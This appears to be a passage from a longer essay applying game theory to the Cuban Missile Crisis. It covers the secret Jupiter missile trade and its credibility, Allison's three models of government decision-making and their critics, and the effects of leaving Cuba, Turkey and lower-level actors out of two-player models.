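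If *k* is below 2.5, both trades are acceptable, but the leaders prefer different ones. This may describe Kennedy's reported fallback, in which U Thant would propose a public trade. Accepting a proposal from the United Nations would have looked less like surrender than accepting one from Khrushchev. If that lowered *k* from 3 to 2, the public trade would be worth −1.5 to Kennedy, which is better than no settlement.

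The example assumes that Khrushchev would refuse the pledge alone, but the Presidium's notes suggest that he would have accepted it. Kennedy did not know this. Let *x* be the chance, as he saw it, that Khrushchev would refuse the pledge alone. Without the secret promise Kennedy can expect

1 × (1 − *x*) − 2*x* = 1 − 3*x*,

and with it he gets 0.5 for certain. The promise is worth making if *x* is above one in six. So it could have been a sensible precaution even though it probably wasn't needed.

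### Admitting that one issue matters less

In the example, each leader knows how much the other values the Jupiters. Trager (2010), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, showed how leaders might learn such things from talk alone when they negotiate over more than one issue.

In his model, one side threatens the other over two issues. It first says which it cares about. The other side then concedes both, one or neither, and the threatening side decides whether to go to war. If only one issue divides them, talk is useless, since a side loses nothing by claiming it would fight.

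Trager's numerical example shows why a second issue changes this. Each side has a 60% chance of caring strongly about each issue. For the threatening side, peace with everything it wants is worth 50 and war is worth 20. Losing an issue lowers the value of peace by 35 if it cares strongly about that issue and by 5 if it doesn't. In equilibrium, a side that says only one issue matters gets that issue for certain. A side that says both matter has a 64% chance of getting both and a 36% chance of getting neither.

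Consider a side that cares only about the first issue. If it admits this, it gets 50 − 5 = 45. If it claims to care about both, it risks getting neither and having to fight for the one it wants, so it can expect

0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 20 = 39.2.

It does better by being honest. A side that cares about neither issue would accept peace with nothing, which is worth 40, but it bluffs because it can expect 46.4 from claiming both. The claim is still informative, because it raises the other side's estimate of the chance that the claimant would fight unless it got both issues from 36% to 69%.

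Trager mentions 1962 only in a list of crises, and gives its three issues as the missiles in Cuba, the Jupiters and the no-invasion pledge. His logic suggests that Kennedy's private flexibility about Turkey on the last weekend made him more convincing about Cuba, because a leader who says that some issues are not worth a war is easier to believe when he says that another is.

The model also helps explain Khrushchev's two letters, although it allows only one message. On Friday he asked for Cuba's safety, and on Saturday he also asked for the Jupiters to be removed. In Trager's equilibrium, a side that says both issues matter either cares about both or cares about neither. The Americans also had the first letter as evidence. According to Framel, Llewellyn Thompson, the president's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought that letter showed what Khrushchev really felt. The Presidium's notes support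 Thompson's view, as they show that Khrushchev was trying to improve on terms he could already accept.

The messages in Trager's model work equally well in public or private, so the model can't explain the secrecy by itself. He cites an argument by James Morrow that linking issues can make a leader look weak. A leader worried about this has a reason to admit only privately that an issue matters less to him.

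### Why Khrushchev could believe the promise

In the invented example, the secret promise is worth 1.5 to Khrushchev only if he is sure that Kennedy will keep it. He needs at least 1 point from it, so he must think there is at least a two-thirds chance that Kennedy will remove the Jupiters. His own missiles had left Cuba by 8 November, more than five months before the last Jupiter came down. No court could enforce the promise and, by Bundy's account, the Americans meant to treat it as void if any Soviet mentioned it.

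In 2013, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo offered one reason to believe secret promises. As Framel summarises her argument, a secret concession is risky for the leader who makes it, because the other side can always reveal it. This risk makes the promise credible if the leader would face serious opposition at home and the other side knows this.

Because disclosure would cancel the promise, Khrushchev would lose by talking while he still expected the Jupiters to go. If Kennedy broke his word, Khrushchev would have nothing left to protect and could reveal the deal. Suppose exposure would then lower Kennedy's payoff by 3 points, as much as a public trade would, provided people believed Khrushchev. Keeping the promise lowers it by half a point, so Kennedy does better to keep it if the chance that people would believe Khrushchev is above one in six.

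A signed letter would have raised that chance almost to certainty, which helps to explain why Khrushchev asked for one. Robert Kennedy's refusal also makes sense, because a letter would have been useful to Khrushchev only for the few months until the Jupiters left, but dangerous to the Kennedys for the rest of their careers. Without one, the promise was a little less secure, but Khrushchev had much less to reveal afterwards.

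In his cable of 30 October, Dobrynin reported that Robert Kennedy gave his word instead of a letter, and named Rusk and Thompson as two others who knew of the understanding and would confirm it. Kennedy also reminded him that the president had kept an earlier oral promise to Khrushchev to withdraw some American troops from Thailand. Those troops had gone there in May, and the president decided on the withdrawal after Khrushchev appealed to him privately in June. This fits a theory by Anne Sartori, whom Framel also discusses, that private diplomacy works because a leader caught bluffing will find it harder to bargain later.

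Dobrynin took the letter back before he had instructions from Moscow, reasoning that refusing would only weaken Kennedy's firm statements. He advised his government to respect the secrecy and keep the private channel open for other disputes. The channel gave both sides something to lose beyond the Jupiters, and so a further reason to behave.

The promise was also easier to believe because the Americans already wanted the Jupiters out. Rusk recalled proposing that they tell the Soviets about the removal because the missiles "were coming out in any event", and asking Robert Kennedy to pass this on as information. If the missiles had been certain to come out anyway, the promise would have needed no enforcement, but it would also have been worth less to Khrushchev. Removing them turned out to be harder than Rusk implied.

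### How the Jupiters left

The National Security Archive has used declassified records to reconstruct the removal of the Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Turkey's foreign minister announced in January 1963 that his government had agreed to the removal, but the Turkish generals were reluctant. The Americans offered to replace the Jupiters with patrols by submarines carrying Polaris missiles, and to deliver F-104 fighter-bombers early. In March a US general held secret talks with the Turkish military, and the White House reversed planned cuts in military aid.

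The dismantling in Turkey began on 15 April. McNamara told the president on 25 April that the last missile "came down yesterday", about four weeks past the five months Robert Kennedy had mentioned. The United States could have used the Turkish objections as an excuse to break its word, but it paid to overcome them.

Nobody could hide the removal of the Jupiters from Turkey, so the Americans hid its connection with Cuba. They described the removal as a modernisation of NATO's forces. To make it less conspicuous, they also took the Jupiters out of Italy, which Robert Kennedy had not promised Dobrynin. The US Air Force dismantled the missiles without knowing about the deal. McNamara told John McNaughton, the Pentagon lawyer in charge, not to ask why he had been given the job. On 30 March the State Department reminded its embassies in Ankara and Rome to avoid any "fallacious comparison" with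 the Soviet withdrawal from Cuba.

The Turks, one part of the audience, found out anyway. İsmet İnönü told the Turkish parliament in 1970 that "we … learned" in 1963, when he was prime minister, of an American deal with the Soviet Union. How they learned of it is unclear. The alliance survived, which may mean that the Kennedys exaggerated the harm openness would do. But the Turks had received submarines, aircraft and aid by then, and learning of a deal in 1963 differed from hearing the president announce one at the height of the crisis.

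### Private signals in practice

Framel's study is the most direct attempt to compare the public and private signals of 1962. He used the White House tapes and histories based on Soviet records to trace what each leader communicated and how the other interpreted it. He concluded that private messages were more than a by-product of the public confrontation. Both leaders often misread military moves and public statements, and turned to private channels to express themselves more clearly.

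Some of his evidence is weak. He writes that Kennedy's speech did not sway Khrushchev, but the Presidium recalled its more distant ships the next morning. He also says that on 24 October ExComm mistook the dismantling of the missiles for camouflage, but the Presidium didn't agree even in principle to withdraw them until the next day.

The events of the last weekend weaken the claim that private messages were clearer. Khrushchev explicitly promised to remove the missiles in his public letter but not in his private one. The two men who discussed the Jupiters on 27 October left conflicting accounts of what had been said. The Americans understood that conversations could be unclear. On 18 October Thompson had advised sending Khrushchev a written message, so that he would have to reply in writing and there would be no "fuzzy conversation". Nine days later they chose to discuss Turkey in conversation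 because some ambiguity on that subject suited them.

Framel argues more convincingly that neither kind of signal simply outweighed the other. Khrushchev wrote his private letter after reports of American military preparations, and the final settlement combined published letters with a secret conversation. Framel acknowledges that the use of both may reflect the stakes. Leaders facing nuclear war will try every channel they have, so the crisis is a poor guide to how much private communication matters in ordinary disputes.

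### What later leaders learned

The secrecy also affected people outside the bargain. The Nation traces the official story of a victory through firmness to a December 1962 article in the *Saturday Evening Post*. Kennedy helped the magazine brand Stevenson's idea of a trade a "Munich", which, in Fearon's terms, raised the audience costs of compromise for later presidents.

Another popular story reduced the settlement to a clever trick. According to the History News Network, the traditional account is that Robert Kennedy suggested accepting Khrushchev's first letter and ignoring the second. This was called the "Trollope ploy", after Anthony Trollope's novels, in which a woman treats a casual romantic gesture as a marriage proposal. In this version the demand about Turkey was ignored, when in fact the president had quietly met it.

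Critics of the cover-up argue that it taught later leaders to rely too much on firmness. Bayes' rule shows how this could happen. Suppose a later president thinks it equally likely that an opponent will yield to threats alone or only to threats combined with concessions. If he believes that Kennedy conceded nothing, the Soviet withdrawal will make him certain that threats alone are enough. If he knows that Kennedy made concessions, he will still consider the two possibilities equally likely, because the Soviets would have withdrawn in either case.

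The argument has two weaknesses. Kennedy's no-invasion pledge appeared in a published letter, so anyone who thought he had conceded nothing had overlooked it. Khrushchev had also probably decided to withdraw before he heard about the Jupiters, so the secrecy hid more about what Kennedy was willing to give than about what it took to persuade Khrushchev.

Bundy listed nine men in the room when the president approved the message, and recalled that they agreed to tell no one else. Vice-President Lyndon Johnson was not on the list. He became president thirteen months later and took the country deeper into the war in Vietnam, so he is the leader most likely to have been misled by the official story. But McNamara, Rusk and Bundy, who stayed on as his senior advisers and supported the escalation, were on the list. They knew that Kennedy had made a trade, so the secrecy can't explain their faith in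 firmness.

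## Who the players were

Howard, Fraser and Hipel, Brams, Wagner, Powell, Zagare and Kilgour, and Dixit and Skeath all built games with two players, one American and one Soviet. In *Game Theory and a New Insight into How the Cuban Missile Crisis Was Resolved* (2023), each player's aims also conflict with those of "the other player". The United States promised in October 1962 to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, and the airmen who dismantled them the next spring did not know about the promise. Formal models treat these airmen and the men who made the promise as one player.

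### When a government can be one player

A player must rank outcomes consistently, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it must also prefer A to C. A committee that decides by majority can have inconsistent preferences even if each member's are consistent. In the first week of the crisis, the options included a large air strike, a small one and no military action. The Joint Chiefs wanted the large strike and preferred no action to the small one. Suppose a second group of advisers wanted the small strike, then the large one, then no action, and a third wanted no action, then the small strike, then the large one. If the three groups were the same size, a majority would prefer the large strike to no action, no action to the small strike, and the small strike to the large one. No set of payoffs could then describe what "the United States" wants.

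ExComm advised and Kennedy chose, so a modeller can treat Kennedy as the American player and his advisers as sources of information. This lets the modeller concentrate on how each side reacts to the other. But such a model cannot explain anything an American official did without Kennedy's approval.

### Three explanations of the blockade

*Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969), by the political scientist Graham Allison, is the best-known challenge to the assumption that each government acted as a single player. Allison expanded the article into the book *Essence of Decision* two years later. In the article, he asked readers to imagine watching chess on a screen that shows only the moves. They would assume that one person was moving the pieces to win. After several games they might suspect a loose alliance of organisations, each moving its own pieces by routine, or several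 people with different aims bargaining over every move. Allison explained the blockade in each of these three ways.

In the rational-actor explanation, the U.S. government compared six courses of action and chose the best, a blockade. The others were doing nothing, diplomacy, a secret approach to Castro, an invasion and an air strike. The blockade was firm but less sudden than an attack, and it left the next step to Khrushchev. Any clash would happen at sea in the Caribbean, where the Americans were strongest. The same reasoning gave the government good reason not to trade the Jupiter missiles, because an offer would invite further demands and confirm European doubts about American protection. Kennedy secretly made the trade anyway, so an account that assumed the government's public reasoning was its only reasoning got this part wrong.

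The organisational explanation starts from what the armed forces and agencies were equipped to do. Most of ExComm at first wanted a "surgical" strike on the missiles alone. The air force worked out the details from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba. American manuals classed the Soviet missiles as "mobile", so the planners thought only extensive bombing would work. In the second week a closer look showed that moving a missile took six days, and the limited strike became a realistic option. By then Kennedy had chosen the blockade, partly because the missiles had been classed as mobile.

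Allison found the same pattern in the blockade. According to published accounts, Kennedy had made the navy stop ships closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time. But Allison inferred from where sailors boarded the *Marucla* that the navy had probably kept to its original line, up to 500 miles out. He admitted that his reconstruction was somewhat speculative.

Allison's organisational argument also affects Zagare's comparison of 1962 with 1914. Zagare treats Russia's partial mobilisation as a limited response, like the blockade. Allison held that the Russian army had no routine for a partial mobilisation, so the Tsar could choose only between full mobilisation and none. If Allison was right, Zagare's game gives Russia a move that its army could not properly carry out.

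The governmental-politics explanation attributes the blockade to bargaining among officials. Kennedy had staked his authority on the claim that there were no offensive missiles in Cuba, and Allison reports his first reaction as "He can't do that to me!" He leaned towards an air strike. On Wednesday 17 October he left Washington to campaign, and by the time he returned three of the men he trusted most, McNamara, Robert Kennedy and Sorensen, had united behind the blockade. He had less confidence in the supporters of a strike, who included the Joint Chiefs, Acheson and CIA director John McCone. On Thursday evening he tentatively chose the blockade. Robert Kennedy later said that if six of the fourteen people involved had been president, "the world might have been blown up".

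### How strong the challenge is

Many readers of Allison's *Essence of Decision* concluded that models of states as rational actors could not explain the crisis. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, replied that Allison had tested too simple a version. His rational actor decides once, knows what each option will lead to and seems to have a single goal. His narrative describes many possible Soviet reactions, but his model does not include them, and the book never mentions Nash equilibrium. In effect, he had shown the limits of a theory of isolated decisions, whereas game theory studies decisions that depend on one another.

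Bendor and Hammond illustrate the difference with a small game about the discovery of the missiles. The United States chooses how closely to inspect Cuba, and the Soviet Union chooses whether to send missiles. The American payoff is listed first.

| | USSR: send missiles | USSR: send none |
|---|---|---|
| **US: inspect closely** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **US: inspect casually** | −1, 1 | 2, 0 |

In every cell of the payoff matrix, one side would do better by switching, so the only equilibrium is in mixed strategies. With these payoffs, the Americans inspect closely a third of the time and the Soviets send missiles three-fifths of the time. Each government can therefore surprise the other even when both act rationally.

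Allison's findings about the U-2 flights only partly fit a game that treats the United States as a single player. No U-2 flew over western Cuba between 5 September and 14 October. Part of that gap fits a single player weighing risks, because American officials feared that losing another plane would lead to demands for an end to the flights. The last ten days don't fit. By 4 October the officials in charge of reconnaissance suspected missiles and had decided on a flight, but the CIA and the air force then argued over whose pilots would fly it, a delay that nobody choosing for the country as a whole would have wanted.

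Bendor and Hammond also think that Allison was too critical of routines. Without routines, nobody could have photographed the missile sites or mounted a blockade at short notice. Nor does a simple rule guarantee predictable behaviour. If you start with 0.4 and repeatedly replace *x* by 3.7*x*(1 − *x*), the results run 0.888, 0.368, 0.861 and so on without settling down. So even if the navy only follows its manual, modellers can safely leave it out of the game only if the leaders can predict what following the manual will lead to.

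Of Bendor and Hammond's criticisms, the one of the political explanation matters most for how many players a model needs. A president appoints his senior officials and can dismiss them, so it is unclear why he would need to bargain with them. Bendor and Hammond found little sign of bargaining in ExComm, and no evidence that Kennedy preferred some option other than the blockade. They add that people with the same goals may argue fiercely because they disagree about what will work. If the advisers shared Kennedy's goals and differed only in their beliefs, a modeller loses little by treating the whole team as one badly informed player.

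The reply works well for the civilians. Kennedy wanted an air strike at first, but he could have changed his mind because he learned more. According to Dixit and colleagues, he was impressed by a CIA assessment that some missiles were already operational, which made any attack more dangerous. The reply works less well for the Joint Chiefs, who wanted to get rid of Castro as well as the missiles. On 28 October Kennedy said that the military were "mad" and had wanted to invade, and that it was lucky McNamara was at the Pentagon.

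### Two coalitions in the story, two men in the equations

Dixit and colleagues accept much of Allison's evidence but not his conclusion that game theory can't explain the crisis. They say the crisis was a game among many people, aligned in two broad coalitions. Kennedy and Khrushchev were the leading players, but each had to deal with colleagues whose aims and information differed from his own, and neither fully controlled what they did.

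On the American side, a straw vote on 20 October favoured the blockade over an air strike by eleven to six. Some advisers changed their minds completely. Within days, Bundy went from favouring no action to favouring a surprise air attack. McNamara began by arguing that the missiles hardly changed the military balance, but by 27 October he was urging an invasion. Outside ExComm, Senator William Fulbright told Kennedy that the blockade seemed "the worst alternative". Giving each adviser his own fixed payoffs would not capture these changes in what individual advisers wanted.

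The evidence on the Soviet side is thinner. According to later memoirs, Khrushchev decided almost alone to send the missiles, and other members of the Presidium thought it a reckless gamble but approved it. Another claim is that Khrushchev wanted to defy the blockade until Anastas Mikoyan, the first deputy premier, insisted on caution.

The Americans misjudged who the Soviet players were. When Khrushchev's tougher public letter arrived on 27 October, members of ExComm concluded that hard-liners had forced it on him, or even that he had lost power. In fact the Presidium had discussed and approved both letters. A hypergame, in which each side may have a different list of players in mind, could represent this mistake by putting a second Soviet player on the Americans' list only.

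Dixit and colleagues model the crisis as a war of attrition with only two players. Generals, pilots and submarine captains affect the model only through the daily risk of war. Only their narrative covers what these people wanted, what they knew and how they influenced their leaders.

Replacing a person with a probability is reasonable if that person would behave the same way whatever the players did. The method may suit a pilot who gets lost, but it suits LeMay badly, since he wanted Soviet radar to see his bombers. It also leaves out the advisers' influence on the terms of the settlement, because subordinates in the equations can only start a war.

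### Cuba

There is a fair argument for leaving Cuba out of the game: Soviet troops guarded and controlled the missiles, so only Moscow could remove them. Allison gives this as the reason ExComm dropped the idea of a secret message offering Castro a choice between breaking with Moscow and being overthrown. According to Dixit and colleagues, Castro had even been reluctant to accept the missiles because he feared they would provoke an American invasion.

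But Castro could still make the crisis more dangerous. On 27 October he ordered his anti-aircraft gunners to fire on all American planes over Cuba, and he refused the Soviet ambassador's request to withdraw the order. The day before, he had written the letter about a nuclear first strike that horrified Khrushchev.

In Dixit and Skeath's textbook game, soft Soviet leaders keep their missiles as long as the risk of war is below 60%. If American measures create a 40% risk, that is too little to move them. If Cuban gunfire creates a separate 40% risk, the chance of escaping both is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The total risk is then 64%, so the Soviet leaders withdraw, and Castro's defiance would have helped Kennedy get the missiles removed.

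Castro wanted the missiles to stay, so he would have held his fire if he had foreseen that firing would encourage Khrushchev to withdraw them. Either he misjudged Khrushchev or he expected an American attack whatever he did. A two-player model leaves Castro out, so it can't be used to examine which was true. The Presidium had already agreed in principle on 25 October to withdraw the missiles, so Castro's conduct was at most one reason Khrushchev settled quickly on the 28th.

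Castro's refusal to admit inspectors had a clearer effect, which a small three-player game can show. The game starts after the Americans and the Soviets have agreed that the Soviet missiles will be withdrawn under UN inspection in return for an American pledge not to invade Cuba. The payoffs are invented and are listed in the order United States, Soviet Union, Cuba.

```
CUBA --- admits inspectors ------------------------> (1, -2, -2)
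 |
 +------ refuses --- US --- inspects ships at sea --> (0.5, -2, -1)
                      |
                      +---- calls off the deal -----> (-2, -3, -4)
```

If Cuba refuses, the United States does better by inspecting at sea (a payoff of 0.5) than by calling off the deal (−2). Castro can foresee this, so he refuses. He would give way if he believed a threat to call off the deal, but he has no reason to believe it. The Soviet Union has no move, although Khrushchev made the promise that was broken.

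Cuba's payoffs here are inferred from what Castro did, so the game doesn't independently explain his choice. It does show why treating Cuba as part of the Soviet player is misleading. In a two-player model, the missing inspection looks like Khrushchev breaking his word, whereas adding Cuba makes it the choice of a government that had not agreed to the terms. That choice also left Cuba without a formal no-invasion pledge, because Kennedy had made his pledge depend on verification.

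### Turkey and NATO

The two leaders settled Turkey's part of the bargain without asking Turkey. American officials expected the Turks to object because the Jupiters gave them prestige. Dixit and colleagues add a better reason, which is that missiles on Turkish soil were a firmer sign that the United States would defend Turkey than a submarine, which could sail away at short notice.

In a two-player model, allies can appear only as part of Kennedy's payoff. The earlier example of the secret trade included them by subtracting three points from his score if the promise became public. If Turkey had been a player, it could have refused to let the missiles go or asked for something in return.

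Kennedy's promise put Turkey in a strong bargaining position without its knowledge. In that example, Kennedy would lose three points if he broke the promise and people believed Khrushchev's account of it. With an even chance that they would, breaking it would lose him 1.5 points on average, so he would offer Turkey concessions worth up to 1.5 points to him to give up the missiles. Without the promise, he would have offered only what replacing some obsolete weapons was worth to him. Turkey could have demanded more if it had known about the promise, so secrecy helped Kennedy bargain with his ally as well as protecting him from his critics. Turkey did get weapons and aid in return, but it is unclear whether it learned of the promise while it was still bargaining.

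NATO helped Kennedy in another way, because its approval of the bases gave him a reason not to announce their removal on his own. A negotiator often gains from having a partner who would object, because the other side then has less reason to press for more. Khrushchev agreed to keep the removal secret. A model in which Kennedy could choose a public trade leaves out part of the reason his refusal to make one was believable.

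### Scattered decisions and unknown dangers

In *The Missiles of 1962*, the political scientist Peter Katzenstein (2025) argues that people at many levels of the American and Soviet armed forces helped to decide whether the crisis became a war. Adding only Cuba and Turkey to a model would therefore still leave out people he considers important. One of his examples, from Scott Sagan's research on nuclear accidents, is a sentry in Minnesota who shot at an intruder on 25 October that turned out to be a bear. The wrong alarm then sent pilots in Wisconsin running to their aircraft, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

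Katzenstein's deeper objection is to how strategists think about danger. He distinguishes *risk*, where people can attach probabilities to what may happen, from *uncertainty*, where they can't. He counts 102 uses of "risk" in Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*, 75 of "chance" and only 10 of "uncertainty". Katzenstein thinks Schelling understood the difference but used "chance" so loosely that many followers thought leaders could adjust the danger of war like a dial. He prefers the psychologist James Blight's account, in which the leaders at the worst moments were terrified that nuclear war was possible and had stopped weighing how probable it was. When someone described the crisis to McNamara as a game of chicken, he exploded: "It was not a game and there were no chickens."

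Katzenstein says that an American advantage of seventeen to one in nuclear weapons should have stopped a rational Khrushchev from sending the missiles. This is a good objection to models in which each side knows what the other wants, but game theorists can partly answer it. In Wagner's model, Khrushchev is also rational, but he sends the missiles because he underestimates the chance of an attack.

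Decisions scattered among many people are harder to model. Katzenstein draws on the political theorist Jairus Grove, who sees any launch decision as the product of relations among thousands of people and a mass of equipment, with the president as one part of the whole. A modeller can always add another player, but Bendor and Hammond's complaint about the political explanation applies here with more force. An account with so many variables can't show which of them mattered, and it would fit a war as easily as a peaceful ending. It is useful for finding dangers that a two-player model wouldn't lead anyone to look for.

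An exact probability is not always needed, because a range is sometimes enough. In the Georgia game, a threat makes sense only if the chance that the Soviet leaders are hard is below 3/11, or about 27%. If Kennedy knew only that the chance was between one in three and one in two, he could rule out a threat, because the whole range is above that limit. If it could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, the answer would depend on how cautious he was. Ben-Haim and Hipel's robustness test works without probabilities.

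A range of probabilities does not help with a danger that nobody has thought of. At a conference in Havana in 1992, McNamara learned that Soviet forces in Cuba had had tactical nuclear weapons, and Katzenstein reports that he had to hold on to the table to steady himself. Dixit and colleagues write that American surveillance had found such weapons on 26 October 1962. Both accounts may be right, since photographs can show a rocket launcher but not whether it has a nuclear warhead. ExComm could have guessed at that danger, but it had no such clue to the nuclear torpedoes on the Soviet submarines. A modeller can add a branch for whatever else might go wrong, much as Schelling did, but the branch needs a probability, and ExComm had no way to estimate one for a weapon it did not know was there.
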